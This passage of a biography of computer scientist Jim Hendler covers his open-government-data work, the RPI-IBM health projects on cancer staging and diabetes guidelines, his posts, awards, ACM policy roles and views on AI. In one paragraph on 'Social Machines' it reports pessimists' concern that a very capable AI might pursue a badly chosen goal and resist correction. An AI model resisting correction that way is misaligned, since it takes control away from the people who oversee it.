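*Data-govWiki* (Ding, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2010), which Hendler and McGuinness co-wrote, reported that the project had produced 5 billion triples by March 2010. The data covered government spending, environmental records, and the cost and use of public services. The group followed the wiki with a larger portal, which *TWC LOGD* (Ding, Lebo and colleagues, 2011) described, and the total later passed 8 billion, according to RPI's *Linking Open Government Data*. These totals are less impressive than they sound, because a table with a million rows and fifty columns gives 50 million triples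 before anyone has linked it to anything. The 8 billion came from hundreds of datasets, some of them from outside data.gov. The federal chief information officer, Vivek Kundra, said in May 2010 that data.gov had more than 250,000 datasets, so the group had converted only a small fraction of them.

The work led to two advisory roles. In 2010 the US government made Hendler an "Internet Web Expert", and in 2013 New York State appointed him its Open Data Advisor. In its faculty profile, RPI credits him with helping in the "development and launch" of data.gov. He can't have done much for the original launch, since he started his project after it. RPI's *World Wide Web Expert Jim Hendler Named Head of Computer Science Department* (2012) had described his role more carefully, as providing guidance to the project.

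### HEALS and the work with IBM

On 17 May 2017, RPI and IBM announced a five-year centre directed by Hendler, the Center for Health Empowerment by Analytics, Learning, and Semantics (HEALS). According to RPI's *IBM and Rensselaer Team To Research Chronic Diseases With Cognitive Computing* (2017), the centre aimed to identify early which people were at risk of chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension, and to give their doctors advice that fitted each person's circumstances. It planned to combine medical knowledge with data from questionnaires, fitness trackers and social networks. Hendler said the goal was to use Watson, IBM's AI system, for this.

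The centre combined sources in knowledge graphs, networks of facts in which labelled relations connect people, diseases, drugs and other things. Its researchers used them for tasks such as recommending recipes and suggesting substitute ingredients, and RPI also lists work on turning personal health data into written summaries. One of the clearest results was about breast cancer and was only loosely related to the centre's stated aim of preventing chronic disease.

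Doctors assign a tumour a stage from 0 to IV, which helps determine treatment. The American Joint Committee on Cancer publishes the staging rules. The seventh edition used three features: the tumour's size (T), the number of lymph nodes affected (N) and whether the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body (M). The eighth edition added the tumour's grade and the status of three receptors: HER2, oestrogen and progesterone. In *Knowledge Integration for Disease Characterization* (2018), Seneviratne, Rashid and colleagues, including Hendler, counted the combinations of features that determine a stage.

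| | Seventh edition | Eighth edition |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3 | 7 |
| Combinations for all stages | 19 | 407 |
| For stage IA | 1 | 57 |
| For stage IIIB | 3 | 92 |
| For stage IV | 1 | 1 |

Stage IV needs only one combination because any cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body is stage IV, whatever its other features. For the other stages, a doctor using the manual has to work through a long decision tree and can easily make a mistake. The RPI and IBM team automated the process:

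1. The team put the combinations for each stage into a separate file, using a script to extract the 407 in the eighth edition. Each line is one combination, and it leaves out any feature that makes no difference.
2. Another script turns each line into a statement in OWL. In the seventh edition, for example, anything that belongs to the classes T1, N0 and M0 also belongs to stage IA.
3. The team converts patient records to RDF, keeping a note of where each fact came from.
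4. An inference program looks for patients whose tumours match a combination, adds the stage to their records and writes out the reasons.

The last step was difficult because the team's model of patient records put several links between a patient and a feature such as tumour size, which made the rules awkward to write in OWL. The researchers therefore generated SPARQL queries that did the same job.

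Seneviratne and colleagues also changed how the graph stored a tumour's features. Earlier cancer ontologies had only put a tumour in a class such as T2, so a new edition that moved the boundaries between classes would have made the records wrong. Their graph stored the underlying values as attributes of the tumour, so the program could work out the classes again under new rules.

Each explanation lists the conditions that a tumour met. In the paper's example, the rule for stage IIIA requires a grade 1 tumour, but the sample explanation lists grade 3. This looks like a slip in preparing the paper. A doctor could spot this kind of error in a written explanation but would miss it if the program gave only the stage.

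The team tested the program on 250 randomly chosen records from a US cancer registry. Most patients stayed at the same stage when the program switched from the seventh edition to the eighth, but many did not. Of those at stage IIB under the old rules, 38% stayed there, 45% moved down and 18% moved up, after rounding. These percentages are rough because the group was only about 48 people, or 19% of the sample, and the 5% who moved up to stage IIIB were two or three patients.

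The test was meant to show that the change of edition mattered, and it did. It doesn't show that the program staged patients correctly, because the team did not compare the program's answers with those of cancer specialists. The treatment suggestions were less specific than the staging. They came from a public database that gave options for stage II as a whole, so the program had no separate advice for a patient it moved from IIB to IIA. The system the paper describes did not use Watson.

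*Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations* (Seneviratne, Das and colleagues, 2023), which Hendler also co-authored, was closer to the centre's original subject. It addressed the problem that doctors often ignore automated advice when they can't see where it came from or whether it applies to their patient. An existing diabetes ontology contained treatment rules but did not record their sources. The researchers matched its rules by hand to recommendations in two chapters of the American Diabetes Association's guidelines, and a medical expert checked the matches. A doctor could then see which recommendation a suggestion was based on, how strong the evidence was and which studies supported it.

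They also encoded who had taken part in 41 of the studies that the guidelines cite. This lets a doctor compare a patient with the people in a study and see, for example, that the patient is younger than any of them. About 75% of the studies the researchers examined included African-American patients, and only about half considered adults over 70. A study that includes a group can still have too few of its members to support conclusions about them.

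These projects still needed a lot of manual work. For the cancer system, the team mapped more than 200 values in the drug database and more than 100 in the patient records to terms in existing ontologies. Hendler had hoped in 2001 that markup would become a by-product of ordinary computer use. In HEALS, specialists did much of it, though they could then reuse it for every patient.

Hendler also became director of a broader partnership, the RPI-IBM Artificial Intelligence Research Collaboration, which biographies date to 2019. It paid for research projects and graduate students, and helped RPI hire faculty. Newswise reported the first four hires, who worked on machine learning that protects users' privacy, social media data, discovering new materials, and disinformation.

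### Administrative posts

*Rensselaer Professors James Hendler and Jeffrey Trinkle Selected as 2010 IEEE Fellows* (RPI, 2009) lists Hendler as assistant dean for information technology, though some biographies say he was dean for information technology and web science from 2009 to 2012. By 2012 RPI was calling him director of the Information Technology and Web Science programme. He gave up that role in June 2012 to become head of computer science, a department with about 500 undergraduates and 100 graduate students.

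He was department head for a year at most. On 13 June 2013, RPI reported his appointment as director of the Rensselaer Institute for Data Exploration and Applications and described him as a former department head. The institute was a hub for data projects across the university, in fields from health care to cybersecurity, and could use RPI's supercomputing centre and a Watson system. Hendler was still its director when HEALS began in 2017.

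In June 2022 RPI's president, Shirley Ann Jackson, launched another institute with Hendler as founding director. RPI's *Rensselaer Announces Institute for Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Computing* (2022) describes a plan to combine conventional computers with quantum machines and with neuromorphic ones, whose design imitates neurons. Malatino (2022), in *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute Establishes the Future of Computing Institute*, reported that the university, under a new president, Martin Schmidt, renamed the institute on 22 November. Hendler remained founding director.

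### Posts as of December 2026

RPI's most recent dated confirmation of any of his posts is a 22 May 2026 news item about an award, *Tetherless World Chair of Computer, Web and Cognitive Sciences Jim Hendler receives* (2026), which confirms only the chair. The evidence for his other posts is undated, although his faculty profile was online in this form in late November 2026.

| Post | Where RPI lists it |
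|---|---|
| Tetherless World chair | News item of 22 May 2026; faculty profile |
| Acting head of cognitive science | Faculty profile; department's staff list |
| Special advisor to the Provost | Faculty profile; department's staff list |
| Director of the RPI-IBM Artificial Intelligence Research Collaboration | Faculty profile |

The cognitive science department lists Hendler as "Acting Department Head" in RPI's *Cognitive Science Faculty*, and RPI's management school was using the same title by September 2025. Some biographies call him head of cognitive science. The name of the IBM partnership is less certain, because in May 2024 RPI called it the RPI-IBM Future of Computing Research Collaboration.

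It is also unclear whether Hendler still directs the Future of Computing Institute. RPI described him as its director in May 2024, and *Tetherless World Constellation*, an undated RPI faculty listing, still does. His fuller profile omits the post, as did the management school's in September 2025, so he has probably given it up. The constellation's own page about him is the least reliable source. It still describes him as assistant dean and as recently appointed to lead the Institute for Data, Artificial Intelligence and Computing, a name RPI dropped in 2022.

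## Editorships, fellowships, policy posts and public views on AI

Hendler was editor in chief of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* from January 2005 to December 2008, according to *James Hendler, PhD*, an undated biography from the Business Council of New York State. He moved to RPI halfway through his term. The magazine comes out every two months and publishes peer-reviewed articles on systems that perceive, reason, learn and act. Its staff work with authors to make the articles readable as well as accurate, according to the University of Maryland's *V.S. Subrahmanian Named Editor-in-Chief of IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which is about one of Hendler's successors.

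Hendler also wrote a column for the magazine. In *Revising Our Mission* (2006) he passed on highlights from that year's editorial board meeting to show readers where the magazine was going. In 2007 he wrote a column asking where all the intelligent agents were, and he discussed the responses in the next issue, in *Agents Redux* (2007). He also invited well-known scientists to speculate about the future of AI for a special feature. He and four other former editors looked back on the magazine's first forty years in *Reflections From Former EICs* (O'Leary, Hendler and colleagues, 2025).

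From 2004 to 2017 Hendler was also on the Board of Reviewing Editors of *Science*, whose members are working scientists who advise the journal's staff on which submissions deserve full peer review. According to RPI's faculty profile, he was the first computer scientist to serve on the board. The National Academy of Public Administration makes the same claim in almost the same words, so the two statements probably come from one text and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

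In 2020 he became editor in chief of *Data Intelligence*, then an MIT Press journal. The Business Council and his profile at the research firm Nemertes, which he appears to have written himself, both list the post as current. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear whether he still edits the journal. In the Nemertes profile he says he created a conference on AI planning in 1990 and the International Semantic Web Conference in 2002, and helped create the first Web Science Conference in 2008. He chaired the programme of each.

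### Fellowships and awards

The table lists six fellowships that professional bodies have awarded Hendler, with a dash where his biographies give no reason for the award. He is also a fellow of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association (AAIA), according to the Business Council, and Semantic Technology Institute International made him a fellow in 2009.

| Year | Body | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
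| 1999 | AAAI | — |
| 2007 | British Computer Society | — |
| 2010 | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | "for contributions to artificial intelligence, and development of the Semantic Web" |
| 2011 | American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | Efforts to advance science or its applications |
| 2016 | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | "For contributions to artificial intelligence and the development of the semantic web" |
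| 2018 | National Academy of Public Administration | Advice to government agencies, by Hendler's account |

The Business Council dates Hendler's IEEE fellowship to 2009 and his AAAS fellowship to 2012. RPI announced the IEEE fellowship in December 2009, but he was in IEEE's class of 2010. AAAS announced its fellowship in *Science* on 23 December 2011, according to RPI's *Director of ITWS Department, Jim Hendler, Selected as 2011 AAAS Fellow* (2012). AAAS gave the same general reason for electing all 539 new fellows that year. The ACM wording comes from *James A. Hendler*, an online list of his papers and awards.

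Hendler's National Academy of Public Administration fellowship differs from his others because it has little to do with computing research. RPI's *Professor James Hendler Named a Fellow of the National Academy of Public* (2018) describes it as recognition for outstanding contributions to public administration and policy, and the academy chose 40 people that year. In the Nemertes profile, Hendler wrote that he was the first fellow whose main appointment was in computer science. He also wrote that the academy chose him for advising agencies on both public and classified matters, but outsiders can't assess the classified work.

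The US Air Force gave him its Exceptional Civilian Service Medal in October 2002, about a year after he left DARPA. He has also served on the Air Force Science Advisory Board, according to RPI's *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute Professor James Hendler Named 2016 ACM Fellow* (2016). Either job might explain the medal, but his biographies don't give the reason for it.

AAAI awards the $10,000 Feigenbaum Prize every two years for AI research that uses experimental methods and has been shown to work in real-world domains. The prize can recognize a single achievement or a long record. AAAI presented the 2025 prize on 27 February, at the opening of its annual conference, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2025 award winners* (2025). Hendler received it "for groundbreaking contributions to knowledge representation, planning, and the Semantic Web". Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State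 University also received it, for work on machine learning and sequential decision-making.

Hendler's citation lists only fields of research, which is a little surprising for a prize about real-world results. Dietterich's also lists applications, such as drug design and environmental sustainability. Some of Hendler's real-world results came through his students. Aditya Kalyanpur, who worked on the Pellet reasoner at Maryland, was on the IBM Watson team that won the same prize in 2013. Subbarao Kambhampati, Hendler's collaborator on the PRIAR planner, won AAAI's award for outstanding educators at the 2025 ceremony.

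AAAI named the prize after Edward Feigenbaum, an early leader in applying AI. Hendler told RPI (2025) that Feigenbaum had been his mentor and colleague for more than 30 years. In its announcement, the university mistakenly called the prize annual.

In May 2026 RPI reported that Hendler had received a Knowledge Graph Lifetime Achievement Award, which recognises people who have advanced semantics and knowledge graphs and put them to practical use. His selection marked 25 years since the *Scientific American* article, which RPI says influenced the creation of the Knowledge Graph Conference in 2019. Deborah McGuinness had won the award in 2022, so RPI became the first organisation with two winners.

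Hendler also received a 2012 Strata prize for work on open government data. He dates his Distinguished Service Award from AAAI to 2016, but the Business Council dates it to 2017. In 2010 *Playboy* named him one of the twenty most innovative professors in America.

### Advisory posts

Hendler says that since 1998 he has advised the US departments of defence, homeland security and energy, as well as NASA and the White House. Some of the end dates of his main posts are disputed, though the start dates are not.

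| Post | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Member, Homeland Security Science and Technology Advisory Committee | 2015 | 2019 or 2020 |
| Member, National Academies' Board on Research Data and Information | 2016 | 2020 or 2022 |
| Member, advisory committee to the National Security Directorate, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | 2017 | 2023 |
| Chair, ACM US Technology Policy Committee | 2018 | 2021 |
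| Chair, ACM global Technology Policy Council | 2021 | 2023 or 2024 |

The Business Council gives the earlier dates for the first two posts, and the National Academy of Public Administration gives the later ones. There is no good reason to prefer either set. The academy still lists Hendler as director of RPI's Institute for Data Exploration and Applications, and the Business Council lists his open data role for New York State as current, although the academy says it ended in 2020.

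Biographies also differ on his role in the Web Science Trust, a British charity that supports the study of the web. Some mention that he chaired its board, and others only that he sits on it. Both can be right, because the Business Council lists him as a trustee from 2010 and as chair from 2015 to 2021.

Sources give different dates for Hendler's joining the board of trustees of WAMC, a public radio station in Albany. Some biographies say 2021, but Malatino (2024), in *Rensselaer Professor James Hendler Elected to WAMC Board of Trustees*, reported that WAMC elected him at its annual meeting in May 2024. Her article came out the month after the vote and names the meeting, so 2024 is the better date. The mix-up may have arisen because he had been a regular panellist on *The Roundtable*, WAMC's morning news discussion, since 2018. The station's list of trustees still includes him.

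### The ACM committees

ACM is the largest professional association in computing, with nearly 100,000 members. Its *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership* (2023) describes the US Technology Policy Committee as a non-partisan group of computer scientists who advise legislators, the press and the public. Hendler became the committee's chair in July 2018 for a two-year term, according to Qwoted, a site that puts journalists in touch with experts. He stayed for three years, until July 2021, when ACM made him chair of its Technology Policy Council, which sets the agenda for the association's policy work worldwide. By August, ACM listed Jeremy Epstein as chair of the US committee.

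The end of his term as chair of the council is harder to date. According to the Business Council, he stepped down as chair in 2023 and stayed on as a member. But *ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee Activity Report July 2023-June 2024* (Hankin, 2024) lists him as chair. It also lists Epstein as leader of the US committee, though Larry Medsker had replaced Epstein by September 2023, so the list may be accurate only for the start of the period. ACM dates the term of a later chair, Virginia Dignum, from 2024. This leaves a year in which it is unclear whether Hendler was chair.

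The US committee's best-known statement under Hendler called for a moratorium on the use of facial recognition by companies and governments. The committee also filed a brief with the US Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren, a police officer, had taken money to look up a licence plate. Prosecutors charged him under a federal hacking law, although he had permission to use the police database. A broad reading of that law might have made it a crime for security researchers to break a website's terms of use. The court chose a narrower reading in June 2021. RPI's *James Hendler Named Chair of ACM Technology Policy Council* (2021) calls the brief successful, though the outcome doesn't show that the brief persuaded the judges.

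In 2023 the global council issued eight principles on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. According to ACM, the council was responding to questions about intellectual property, the future of work and human safety, and drew on computer scientists in the United States and Europe.

These collective positions are weak evidence of what any one member believes, although a chair influences what a committee takes up. Medsker (2024) made clear in *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* that the US committee does not necessarily speak even for ACM as a whole. So the call for a moratorium doesn't establish that Hendler wanted facial recognition suspended, and the principles are not a statement of his own views on AI.

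Hendler's own statements in 2021 were more general. "Policy is often made by people who don't understand the technology," he told RPI, and he saw the council's job as giving policymakers the technical background to do better. He wanted it to write about AI, self-driving vehicles, social media and privacy. He also hoped to find a way to balance the conflicting rules of different countries.

### People and machines together

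Hendler wrote his fullest treatment of AI and society for general readers, *Social Machines*, with Alice Mulvehill, who had built decision-support systems for the Air Force and DARPA. Apress published it in September 2016. Berners-Lee had earlier used the term "social machine" for a system in which people do the creative work and computers do the administration. Hendler and Mulvehill were interested in how people who never write a program still contribute knowledge that machines use. For example, IBM's Watson drew on articles by Wikipedia's editors. Hendler had come to a similar view in the 1990s.

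The book responds to both utopian and dystopian predictions about AI. In *Social Machines* (2017), an RPI news item about the book, Hendler said that optimists see reasons for hope and pessimists reasons for fear, but that he and Mulvehill were convinced "the truth lies somewhere in between". They wanted readers to understand the technology well enough to judge for themselves. The field was moving so quickly that they had to rewrite one chapter twice as computers overtook people at Go.

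They thought people and computers did best as partners. They cited the chess "centaur", a team of a person and a computer, which had beaten both the best humans and the best computers. In medicine, a computer could search the scientific literature and spot a rare disease, while a doctor fitted the treatment to the patient's physical and psychological needs.

Chess is now a poor example. Centaurs did well in tournaments in the mid-2000s, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If the only reason to keep a person involved is that the team makes fewer mistakes, that reason disappears once the machine is good enough. The medical argument is better because it depends on understanding what a patient needs and can live with, and a machine could become much better at diagnosis without gaining that understanding.

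In 2016, Hendler warned that people who talk to machines give them new information about themselves, which companies, governments or "even adversarial organizations" could use. His worry was about what people will do with AI. Pessimists make the more extreme argument that a system far more capable than its makers might pursue a badly chosen goal and resist correction. Optimists reply that people will keep control as they improve the technology, and that giving it up would mean losing medical and scientific advances. Mulvehill said in Apress' *Will your next doctor be a human being—or a machine?* (2016) that well-informed people could make "smart decisions about how to use or limit" such technologies. This assumes that people will still be able to limit them, which the pessimists doubt.

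### AI that writes programs

In February 2023, Hendler wrote a letter to *Science*, *Understanding the limits of AI coding*, in response to an article about AlphaCode, a system DeepMind built to solve programming-contest problems. AlphaCode's developers had explained that it worked for small problems, such as tests for computing students, but was far from useful for applications with millions of lines of code, such as a word processor.

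His main point was that writing code is only part of programming, and perhaps the easier part. Human programmers name variables to remind themselves what each is for and leave comments explaining what they did, because someone else will have to maintain the program. Even so, understanding, debugging and extending another person's code is very hard. Software for uses such as an airliner's flight systems also goes through extensive testing before anyone relies on it. AI models did not yet handle maintenance, safety checks or the need for code that users could decipher. Hendler wanted researchers to understand and evaluate these limits before people used the tools in practice.

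The letter's description of what AI can do is out of date, since AI agents now debug and extend large programs. Hendler's argument about checking has held up better. If code is harder to understand than to write, a tool that writes it faster leaves people with more to check, and they may approve programs that nobody has properly read. Other programs can help a great deal by checking the code with automatic tests or, where someone can state exactly what the software must do, mathematical proof, but somebody still has to decide what to test or prove.

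The letter also contains his clearest statement on transparency, in which he cited an ACM policy committee's recommendation to invest more in transparency and accountability for AI algorithms. He was chairing ACM's global council at the time but signed the letter alone, so he probably supported the recommendation personally. It also fits the emphasis on explanation in his health research at RPI and in his 2026 paper with Hogan and colleagues.

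He was less definite about regulation. The letter calls for evaluating AI coding tools before real-world use, but doesn't propose a regulator, a licence or a legal penalty. It leaves open whether companies should test their own systems or have someone else test them, and what should happen to a system that fails. It also doesn't discuss whether AI could escape human control.
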